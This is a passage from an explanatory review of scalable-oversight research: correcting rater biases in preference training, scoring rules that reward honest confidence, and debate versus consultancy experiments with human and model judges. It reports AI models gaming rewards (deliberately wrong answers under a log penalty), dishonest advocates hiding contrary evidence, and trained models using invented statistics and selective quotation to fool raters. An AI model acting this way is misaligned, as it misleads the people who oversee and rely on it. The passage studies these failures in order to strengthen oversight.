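Here δ is 1 if an answer has a named feature, such as being long, and 0 if it doesn't. The number θₖ is how much rater k favours that feature. If both answers have the feature, the extra term is zero and the label counts as usual.

Suppose a long and a short answer have equal scores and θₖ is 1. The formula then gives the long answer a 73% chance of winning. If it wins, the bias explains much of the result, so the label has a weight of 0.27 in the policy update instead of the usual 0.50. If the short answer wins despite the bias, the weight is 0.73.

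Ferrara and colleagues tested the method on a bias of known size by ending each answer with a signature and simulating 60 raters who mostly favoured certain kinds of name. Before training, the smaller of their two main models signed with a woman's name half the time. This rose to 96% after ordinary DPO and to about 55% after BA-DPO. Across two kinds of name and both models, BA-DPO removed 81–95% of the shift that ordinary DPO produced.

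They then used MultiPref, a dataset of choices by 227 real raters, and counted an answer as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other answer. Ordinary DPO lengthened the smaller model's answers from 289 to 385 tokens. BA-DPO lengthened them to between 335 and 341 tokens, about half as large an increase.

Some of the extra length may have been useful, so Ferrara and colleagues also checked how well each trained policy predicted raters' choices. The policy trained with ordinary DPO predicted those choices 13 percentage points better when the answers differed in length than when they didn't, which suggests it relied on length. BA-DPO reduced this gap to two points or less. On the larger model, the gap was smaller to begin with, and BA-DPO reduced it by about half or more.

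These tests measure style and agreement with raters. Another reward model scored the quality of the answers, and nobody checked whether people caught more errors.

#### What the votes can't settle

On MultiPref, the longer answer wins about 73% of the pairs that differ in length, which corresponds to a score advantage of 0.99. This advantage may come entirely from raters overrating long answers, entirely from long answers being better, or partly from each. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the votes are equally likely under all these explanations.

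The votes show how raters differ from one another, but they don't determine the preference that raters share. The policy can learn only that shared preference, because it gets no information about who is rating. By default, BA-DPO keeps the feature about as common as it was in the starting model. Developers can set another target, but they have to decide how common the feature should be.

### Rewarding honest confidence

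A preference for confidence is hard to fix with a penalty on firm wording, because firm wording is appropriate when the answer is right. The squared-error reward described earlier avoids this problem, and a newer version of it rewards a model for getting both its answer and its stated probability q right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), in which Damani and colleagues introduced the method, builds on proper scoring rules, which give the best average score for stating the true probability. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) gives the reward as:

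R = c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

The squared term is called the Brier score. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the rewards are:

| Stated probability | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If the model is right with probability p and states confidence q, its average reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². The slope in q is 2(p − q), so the reward peaks at q = p. The peak is p², so a model that states its confidence honestly still earns more by being right more often. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a similar derivation and adds that the reward provides the right incentive but doesn't guarantee that the trained model will be well calibrated.

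A logarithmic penalty is also a proper scoring rule, but it has no upper limit, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a model could exploit this. If the model has an even chance of being right and states a probability of 50%, replacing the squared penalty with a logarithmic one makes its average reward 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. It could instead get a reward of 0 by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating a probability of 0%. With the Brier score, the honest attempt gets an average of 0.25, which is better than the 0 for a deliberate mistake.

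*Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a logarithmic rule, but it scores the model's confidence in an answer it has already given. This gives the model no incentive to make deliberate mistakes, provided the same reward doesn't also train its answers.

All of these rewards need an answer key to set c. If developers set c by raters' approval instead, the best q would be the chance that the rater approves, so an advocate would learn to predict the judge's mistakes accurately. An advocate facing the earlier hypothetical judge, who approved 70% of assertive wrong answers, would do best to state 70% for an assertive answer it knew to be wrong.

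A calibrated number also helps only if people use it. In Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle study, hedges based on the model's own uncertainty helped people detect errors much less than hedges placed using the answer key. However, the study didn't involve training a model with a scoring rule.

#### Removing a reward model's dislike of hedges

Fein and colleagues corrected reward models without retraining them. They recorded a reward model's internal activity on answers with and without the phrase "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The average difference between the two gives a direction that represents hedging, and they subtracted the part of the activity along that direction.

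Before the correction, the reward models picked the correct answer much less often if it contained a hedge. The correction shrank this penalty, and each model now scored hedged answers higher on questions it got wrong, while still scoring unhedged answers higher on questions it got right. Average accuracy on a standard test stayed at 70.1%. The same method failed for sycophancy, because it couldn't reduce agreement with users' mistakes without also reducing agreement when users were right, or causing other problems.

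These results concern the reward model's choices. Fein and colleagues didn't train a policy on the corrected scores or ask people to judge its answers.

### When a correction goes too far

In a related test, Fein and colleagues labelled answers "low", "medium" or "high" confidence and applied a correction to remove the reward models' preferences among the labels. The correction raised the correlation between the preferred label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. The second model's preferences had already been fairly informative about correctness, and the correction removed some of that information. Halving the correction's strength avoided the loss.

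The same can happen with length. The newer reward models that gave padded answers lower scores had trained on data curated to remove a preference for long answers, and as a result they sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. On MultiPref, an older method with a fixed correction for length removed 77% of the smaller model's growth in answer length, but the trained policy then favoured short answers. At its published strength, the method cut answers to 138 tokens, while the share with Markdown formatting rose above the level under ordinary DPO.

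*Beyond Reward Hacking* gives another example, in which a model had learned to link positive film reviews with certain topics. For reviews that mentioned music, one version of the correction cut the bias score from 13.5 to 2.9, but accuracy fell from 74% to 56%. The second version cut the bias score only to 9.5 but raised accuracy to 88%. On restaurant reviews, the first version reduced the bias and improved accuracy.

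*Reward Bias Substitution* distinguishes two causes of overcorrection. One is a correction that is too strong, which developers can weaken. The other is that the feature being corrected for, such as length, carries useful information as well as bias. A correction of any strength then loses some of that information, so a length penalty can lower the scores of thorough answers.

Correcting for confidence has the same problem. If a judge gave every hedge a bonus, an advocate would hedge no matter how sure it was, and readers would learn nothing from its hedges. Scoring rules avoid this because the reward depends on whether the answer was right.

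### Giving raters more help

Developers could also try to improve labels by giving raters more time, fact-checking tools or a separate question about accuracy. Under the ChatGLM guidelines, annotators were told to consider accuracy and logical consistency, along with fluency, safety and whether the answer met the request, and then gave one overall preference. Hou and colleagues credit detailed criteria with making labels more reliable and consistent, but they don't report a comparison with simpler instructions. Consistent labels can also be wrong, because raters may all miss the same mistake.

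In ChatGLM's human evaluation, the trained model's win rate was 32 percentage points higher than the starting model's in creative writing but only 2 points higher in maths. Hou and colleagues suggest that human preferences depend more on style and formatting than on careful reasoning.

A separate accuracy score helps only if raters can judge accuracy. In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowdworkers marked the fewest factual errors in the assertive answers, although the researchers had found the most errors there. A reward based on the crowdworkers' marks would therefore have favoured an assertive tone.

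More time and better tools don't guarantee accurate ratings either. The programming raters in Wen and colleagues' study and the programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study could all run the code, but both groups still accepted many wrong answers. Neither study varied the time or tools, so raters might have done even worse with less time or weaker tools.

Asking the model to disclose more may work better. In the puzzle study, a precise description of the chosen piece helped people reject wrong moves, because it gave them something they could check.

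These studies measured how well people detect errors, but none of them trained a model on the improved labels. To test whether the improvement lasts after training, researchers could train one copy of a model on labels from hurried raters and another on labels from raters with time and tools. New raters would then judge both copies' answers to questions with known answers. The copy trained on labels from the better-equipped raters might make fewer mistakes, or it might learn to make mistakes that their tools don't catch.

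### Errors that no style measure captures

To correct for length, formatting or a stock phrase, someone has to name the feature and a program has to measure it. In the BA-DPO study, the simulated raters favoured two kinds of name, but Ferrara and colleagues declared only one of these biases. The undeclared bias stayed in the policy, and the declared one only partly went away. Tracking more features helps, but *Reward Bias Substitution* points out that this can rule out a shift in bias only among the features developers track.

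The tactics that Wen and colleagues found, such as invented statistics and subtle fallacies, are much harder to measure. A length penalty lowers the score by the same amount for an invented statistic as for a real one of the same length. Removing the reward for an assertive tone wouldn't expose the invented statistic either, since a model can present a false figure in a neutral sentence.

Some of these tactics could still become named features. A program can check whether a quotation appears in the cited passage, but it can't easily tell whether a genuine quotation is misleading out of context. Subtle fallacies are even harder to detect reliably, because the program would have to follow the argument well enough to judge it. Developers who had such a program could reward sound answers directly instead of correcting a judge who misses the flaw.

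## One advocate compared with two

A developer could use a debate between two models, instead of a program, to look for subtle fallacies and misleading quotations, because each advocate gains by exposing the other's mistakes. How well this protects the judge depends on whether the judge rewards an assertive or detailed style in itself or overlooks errors because of it.

### What an opponent can cancel

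If a judge compares two arguments as the Bradley–Terry formula describes, a bonus for sounding sure cancels out when both advocates sound equally sure. Error masking doesn't cancel this way, because the advocate for the true answer has no mistake to hide.

Take the earlier hypothetical judge, who approves 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones when both are in plain style. An assertive style raises approval of wrong answers to 70%, either through a bonus of 1.25 on the score or through masking. If we convert these rates to scores and let the two answers compete, we get:

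| Effect of the assertive style | Who uses it | True answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | Neither side | 93% |
| Style bonus | Both sides | 93% |
| Style bonus | Only the false side | 79% |
| Error masking | Both sides | 79% |

The third row could describe an honest advocate that is unsure of a true answer and says so, while its opponent bluffs. In the last row, the true answer wins 93% of the time again if the opponent points out the hidden mistake and the judge checks it. But the opponent has to find the mistake, and the judge has to understand the objection.

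These figures assume that an argument is as convincing next to a rival as it is alone, which may not be true of people.

### Three studies with human judges

For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people at New York University, including 12 members of its debate team, to act as both advocates and judges. The participants debated hard questions from QuALITY, the reading test that Wen and colleagues also used. The advocates could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software confirmed as genuine. Because the stories were fiction, the judge couldn't answer from general knowledge.

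Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates were also about a third shorter.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same test with GPT-4-Turbo as the advocate and 21 trained human judges. The judges chose the right answer in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. Separate judgments made without any arguments were right 60% of the time.

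In both studies the judges started with no opinion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) instead tested a subject on which people had strong opinions, COVID-19. Its 68 judges, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical views, assessed whether specific claims about the disease were true. GPT-4o, using reference sources, argued both sides of a claim (debate) or only one (consultancy). Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, after consultancy.

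Debate's advantage was about ten percentage points in each study, but it differed between right and wrong answers. Michael and colleagues report that dishonest consultants won 40% of the time. If half the consultants were dishonest, honest ones must have won about 88% of the time. Rahman and colleagues' figures allow a similar calculation.

| Study and set-up | Right side wins | Wrong side wins | Gain from being right |
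|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, one advocate | 88% | 40% | 48 points |
| Michael and colleagues, two advocates | 84% | 16% | 68 points |
| Rahman and colleagues, one advocate | 84% | 63% | 21 points |
| Rahman and colleagues, two advocates | 70% | 30% | 40 points |

Adding an opponent made it much harder for the wrong side to win. It also made it somewhat harder for the right side, especially in the COVID-19 study. On balance, an advocate rewarded for winning would gain more from being right in debate than in consultancy. Developers want that incentive, but nobody in these studies trained a model on the verdicts.

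#### Advocates who lie badly

Adding an opponent helps judges little if the lone advocate is bad at deceiving them. When Michael and colleagues replaced the human advocates with a 2023 version of GPT-4, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, a difference that could be due to chance. Judges were more accurate when the GPT-4 consultant was dishonest (87%) than when it was honest (74%), perhaps because its deception was easy to detect. Deception by the human advocates, who had debated professionally or for a university team, was harder to detect.

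This fits a pattern in which debate becomes more useful as advocates improve. Results from weak advocates can therefore make consultancy look safer than it is.

### Why judges still chose wrong answers

Michael et al. and Khan et al. each labelled the causes of the wrong verdicts. A verdict could have several causes. A dash means the cause couldn't apply or the researchers had no label for it.

| Share of wrong verdicts | Michael and colleagues: one advocate | Two advocates | Khan and colleagues: one advocate | Two advocates |
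|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest advocate | 52% | – | 74% | – |
| Judge was inattentive | 20% | 38% | 11% | 25% |
| Honest advocate used the evidence poorly | 20% | 46% | 13% | 67% |
| Honest advocate didn't answer the opponent | 0% | 21% | – | 26% |
| Judge trusted the advocate without plausible evidence | – | – | 14% | – |
| Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 8% | 8% | – | – |
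| Judge relied on an honest advocate's superficial behaviour | 8% | 13% | – | – |

The most common problem in consultancy was that a dishonest advocate quoted real passages that seemed to support its answer and left out the ones that refuted it. Judges asked for contrary evidence, but when an advocate offered none, they couldn't tell whether it was hiding evidence or there was none to find. Wen and colleagues saw similar selective quotation in their trained model. An opponent who has read the story can supply the missing passage.

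Inattention, however, contributed to wrong verdicts at a similar rate in both formats, between 5% and 6% of sessions. Michael and colleagues' percentages fit 25 wrong verdicts in consultancy and 24 in debate, so inattention contributed to about five wrong verdicts in the 96 consultancies and nine in the 154 debates. In those debates, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest side, so having an opponent to point out errors did not prevent the mistake.

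By the same arithmetic, rhetoric and style persuaded the judge in about two consultancies and two debates, far too few to compare. The style labels also depend on someone recognising the influence afterwards.

Many of the debate errors look fixable. In a quarter of them, judges stopped after a single round, before either side could reply to the other. Requiring one more round would prevent that. The poor use of evidence might improve with better advocates. But a better dishonest advocate would be harder to answer, so we can't use the share of errors that come from weak rebuttals to predict how much accuracy would rise.

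### Tone and length in these experiments

Khan and colleagues measured how length affects a model judge. They told advocates to write arguments of about 100, 200 or 300 words and had GPT-4-Turbo judge the debates. Longer arguments won more often, and the researchers say judges favoured them even when they were worse.

All of these debates had an opponent, so having one didn't by itself remove the judge's preference for length, as the calculation above would predict when one side writes more than the other. The preference also made it harder to measure whether arguments had improved. In one method, a second model criticised a draft and the advocate revised it. This raised the win rate but also made the arguments much longer, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the advocate won more often because its arguments were better or because they were longer.

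The remedy was to limit each debater to 150 words per round and each consultant to 300, so a judge read at most 900 words over three rounds of either. This was sensible for comparing the two set-ups, and it rules out longer transcripts as the reason debate won. But it also means the main results can't show what advocates would do if they could write more.

There is less evidence on how length affects human judges. In a survey partway through the project, 9 of 16 judges found longer debate arguments easier to judge, though this doesn't show that they judged them more accurately. Thirteen said they relied mostly on the quotations.

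Khan and colleagues ran a further test with model judges that bears more directly on error masking. They compared advocates who could use only prose, only quotations, or both. In both debate and consultancy, judges were least accurate with prose alone and most accurate with quotations alone. Adding prose to the quotations helped the wrong side. An honest advocate was equally free to explain its evidence, so equal access to persuasive language didn't cancel its effect. The test doesn't show whether tone, framing or plain falsehood lowered accuracy, since prose allows all three.

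Rahman and colleagues used two language models to look for particular persuasion strategies in the arguments. Both models detected the use of conflicting evidence in about 67% of debate cases, compared with 43–56% of consultancy cases, while appeals to emotion and rapport were rare. These figures don't measure how sure an advocate sounds, because "the evidence conflicts" can be a hedge or a confident attack.

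A direct test would have an honest and a dishonest debater each argue in a hedged or an assertive tone, with the same claims and quotations in both versions, and show judges all four combinations. If an assertive tone helped only when the other side hedged, judges would simply be favoring the more assertive side. If judges' accuracy also fell when both sides were assertive, the tone would be making errors harder to notice, even with an opponent to point them out.

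### Making advocates more persuasive

Bias matters most when advocates have learned to exploit it. Khan and colleagues approximated this learning by having an advocate write up to 32 versions of each argument and a second model choose the one most likely to convince the judge. Like the judge, the second model hadn't read the story, so it selected arguments that an uninformed judge would accept.

More persuasive advocates made model judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. Selecting for persuasiveness seems to have worked partly by improving the evidence, since stronger debaters used more verified quotations. Khan and colleagues suggest that it helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones because models trained with RLHF already argue well for right answers and badly for wrong ones, so their arguments for wrong answers had more room to improve.

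Kenton and colleagues found a weaker effect across nine tasks, including maths, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, but stronger debaters improved the judge's accuracy only slightly, and choosing the best of four arguments made no clear difference.

Kenton and colleagues also compared debate with letting the judge answer alone. Debate usually helped on reading tasks where the judge couldn't see the text, but the benefit was small or absent on tasks where the judge had the same information as the advocates. Consultancy, their simulated worst case of RLHF, is therefore an easy baseline to beat, as they acknowledge. An advocate who must defend the wrong answer half the time can easily leave a judge worse off than having no advocate.

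#### Training on the judge's verdicts

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, went further and trained the advocates. They first trained Llama 3 8B to argue, using earlier debate transcripts, and then had it write pairs of speeches defending the same answer. After each speech, they recorded how confident a judge based on GPT-4-Turbo was in that answer. They then trained the model to be more likely to produce the more convincing speech.

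One version of the model was trained to win debates and another to win consultancies, in which a lone advocate tries to convince the judge. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. Consultancy training made the consultants better at winning but brought no such improvement in accuracy. Wen and colleagues found a similar result with human raters.

An unmodified GPT-4-Turbo judge sided with the consultant 72% of the time. If the consultant was right in half the cases, the judge must have accepted at least 44% of the wrong answers, even if it accepted every right one. Arnesen and colleagues therefore retrained it on human verdicts so that it wouldn't start out favouring whoever was speaking.

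#### Comparison without rebuttal

Arnesen and colleagues also tried double consultancy, which helps to separate the effect of giving the judge an opposing case to compare from the effect of rebuttal. The judge reads two consultants' cases side by side, one for each answer, but neither consultant sees the other's case, so neither can rebut it.

Giving the judge two consultants, one arguing for each answer, closed most of the gap between consultancy and debate, so much of debate's advantage may come from comparison alone. A judge who overrates fluent arguments will overrate both, and the two errors cancel. But the judge also sees evidence for the true answer, which a lone dishonest consultant would leave out, so the cancelled bias can't explain all of the improvement.

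As advocates became more persuasive, however, debate became more accurate but double consultancy didn't. One possible reason is that debaters had to prepare for an opponent's reply. Training in debate would discourage claims that an opponent could easily refute, whereas a consultant trained alone never has its claims challenged. The effect of rebuttal was small here, with an 8-billion-parameter model and only two speeches per side, and it may grow or vanish with stronger advocates.

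### When the advocate chooses its answer

Kenton and colleagues also studied open consultancy and open debate to approximate ordinary chatbot use. They selected the sessions in which an advocate happened to defend the answer it would have given anyway. On reading tasks, that answer was right 88% of the time.

With a lone advocate, judges were about as convinced when the chosen answer was wrong as when it was right. When the advocate had an opponent, judges were much better at rejecting wrong choices and a little worse at accepting right ones. Overall accuracy on reading tasks was still higher with the lone advocate.

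An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a judge who hears one advocate accepts 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, and that adding an opponent lowers these rates to 85% and 40%. If the advocate is right 88% of the time, the judge is right in 86% of cases without the opponent and 82% with it. The opponent improves the judge's accuracy only when the advocate is right less than 80% of the time. But however often the advocate is right, a right answer is more likely to be accepted than a wrong one by 15 points without the opponent and 45 points with it. A developer who uses the verdicts as a reward should therefore include the opponent, even when someone who only wants an answer might reasonably skip the debate.

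Kenton and colleagues caution that the questions an advocate gets wrong are probably harder than average, so the judge might have struggled with them in any set-up.

#### A critic that is free to agree

Researchers working with 2026 models dropped the requirement to disagree. A strong model proposed an answer to a logic, maths or programming problem, a second copy decided whether to support or attack it, and a weaker judge gave the verdict. In one pairing, with Claude Opus 4.6 as proposer and Opus 4.5 as judge, the judge agreed with the lone proposer every time, so its accuracy matched the proposer's, at 60.8%. Adding the second copy raised the judge's accuracy by about 11 points.

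A critic clearly improved accuracy in five of the eight combinations of models and tasks. Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong answers, as in the human studies.

Another debate researcher objected that a critic who is free to agree isn't an opponent, so the setup was closer to giving the judge a second evaluator than to testing debate. The critic had no reason to attack a wrong answer that it also believed. The team accepted this description and plans to test adversarial versions too.

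The same researcher questioned the main measure, macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on right and wrong answers and favours balanced verdicts. If half the answers are right, a judge who guesses at random scores 0.50 by saying "right" half the time but only 0.40 by saying it 90% of the time. A lone advocate makes judges say "right" more often, so macro-F1 could exaggerate the benefit of a critic. The team recalculated with ordinary accuracy and with a measure on which every random judge scores zero, and the main advantage remained for the stronger pairings.

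A more serious worry is that the judges seem to have largely deferred to the critic. In the three model pairings where the team checked, judges were right in 78–90% of cases when the critic was right but in only 47–56% when the critic was wrong. Replies after the opening statements added little. Adding a second advocate can lead judges to defer to the critic instead of the proposer, and if both advocates are copies of one model, they may miss the same mistakes.

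### Judges who defer or already believe

People also defer to language models. *Confirmation bias* reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment in which people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than people alone or the model alone. This result had looked like evidence that conversation helps people catch a model's errors.

On general-knowledge questions, though, people did best when they didn't consult the model. Conversations that ended in a right answer averaged 4.5 turns, compared with 5.6 for those that ended in a wrong one. Harder questions would produce longer conversations anyway, so this doesn't show that talking did harm. It does suggest that people succeeded in a simpler way, by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest.

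Suppose someone knows the answer to 40% of the questions and accepts the model's answer on the others, where it is right 75% of the time. That person scores 85% without detecting any of the model's errors on the questions they don't know. If the questions get harder and they know only 5%, while the model is still right on 75% of the rest, they score about 76%, barely better than the model.

The QuALITY debates avoid this problem because nobody could already know the stories. *Confirmation bias* looked for it where knowledge could matter. In a preliminary experiment, people who chatted with GPT-3.5 answered 69% of hard questions correctly, compared with 75% for the model alone. Another group also saw a short argument for each possible answer and scored 73%, which wasn't significantly different from the model's score. This was a limited form of debate, with a single round of arguments and no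 replies.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They all read GPT-4's answer and could check it online. Half also got suggestions from the same model about what to look up, but these gave them no overall advantage. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answers after research, even when those answers were wrong.

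This is troubling for any scheme that relies on judges to check things for themselves, since doing their own research is supposed to protect them from a persuasive tone. People who had read the model's answer first may have looked for support for it and found some. The result covers one kind of assistance, and the researchers say we can learn little from it about fuller debates.

In a study by Rahman and colleagues, when a lone advocate defended a false position that the judge already held, the judge still held it afterwards in 81% of sessions. When the advocate attacked a judge's correct belief, about half of the judges gave it up. Adding an opponent appeared to protect correct beliefs. Among judges who started out highly confident and correct, 13% switched to the wrong answer after debate, compared with 27% after consultancy, where they heard only one advocate.

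Debate was less successful at correcting confident mistakes. Of the judges who had been highly confident and wrong, 33% changed their minds after debate and 42% after consultancy. That difference could be due to chance, but it is no evidence that an opponent helps people correct a firm error. A judge's prior belief favours one particular side, unlike a bias toward confident answers, so matching the advocates' style can't cancel it.

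### Errors that advocates can look for

If judges make predictable mistakes, a debate protocol could be designed to tolerate some of them. One theoretical proposal starts with a large argument that the advocates break into small questions, some of which go to a human. One advocate, Alice, claims that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to show that it is false. Bob also gets a limited right to overrule the human:

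1. Bob commits to a rule that says which of the human's answers he rejects.
2. The rule may cover no more than a small fraction of questions, ε, measured on an agreed collection of questions.
3. When the debate reaches a question that the rule covers, Bob supplies the answer himself.

Bob can replace those answers with anything he likes, so Alice wins only if her case holds up under every replacement he is allowed to make. If humans are wrong on at most 1% of the questions and ε is 1%, Bob can choose exactly the questions they get wrong, so Alice can't prove a falsehood by relying on human mistakes. In practice, Bob's rule could be a frozen copy of Bob, which developers would test on sample questions to make sure it doesn't reject too many.

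Choosing the collection of questions is difficult because a dishonest advocate has no reason to ask ordinary ones. Humans might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, perhaps because they confuse the chance that a sick person tests positive with the chance that a person who tests positive is sick. An argument that depends on ten ordinary answers would then have about a 90% chance of getting all ten right. If a dishonest advocate builds its case from that confusion and humans get half of its questions wrong, the chance falls to about one in a thousand.

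Measuring Bob's allowance on ordinary questions would let him reject every question of this kind, because they make up only 1% of ordinary questions. He might also be able to block any conclusion about a rare disease, true or false, because all the human answers that matter could fall within 1% of ordinary questions.

Developers could instead measure the allowance on the questions that trained advocates actually ask. They can collect those questions by watching debates, but they can't assume that humans rarely get them wrong. If humans get half of them wrong, an allowance of 1% hardly helps.

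Setting ε is also hard when nobody knows the correct answers. The protocol's designer suggests paying for better answers to a sample of questions, for instance from teams of experts with more time, to estimate how often ordinary judges are wrong. Another option is to raise ε until the system stops being useful and then lower it a little. That keeps the system useful but doesn't establish that it is safe.

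Rater biases may be too widespread for this kind of allowance. The confusion about medical tests affects one sort of question, but an advocate can use a firm tone on any question. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, crowdworkers missed factual errors in at least 22% of the assertive answers. If judges did as badly on the small questions within a debate, Bob would need the right to overrule more than a fifth of their answers, and he could use that right to defeat most true arguments.
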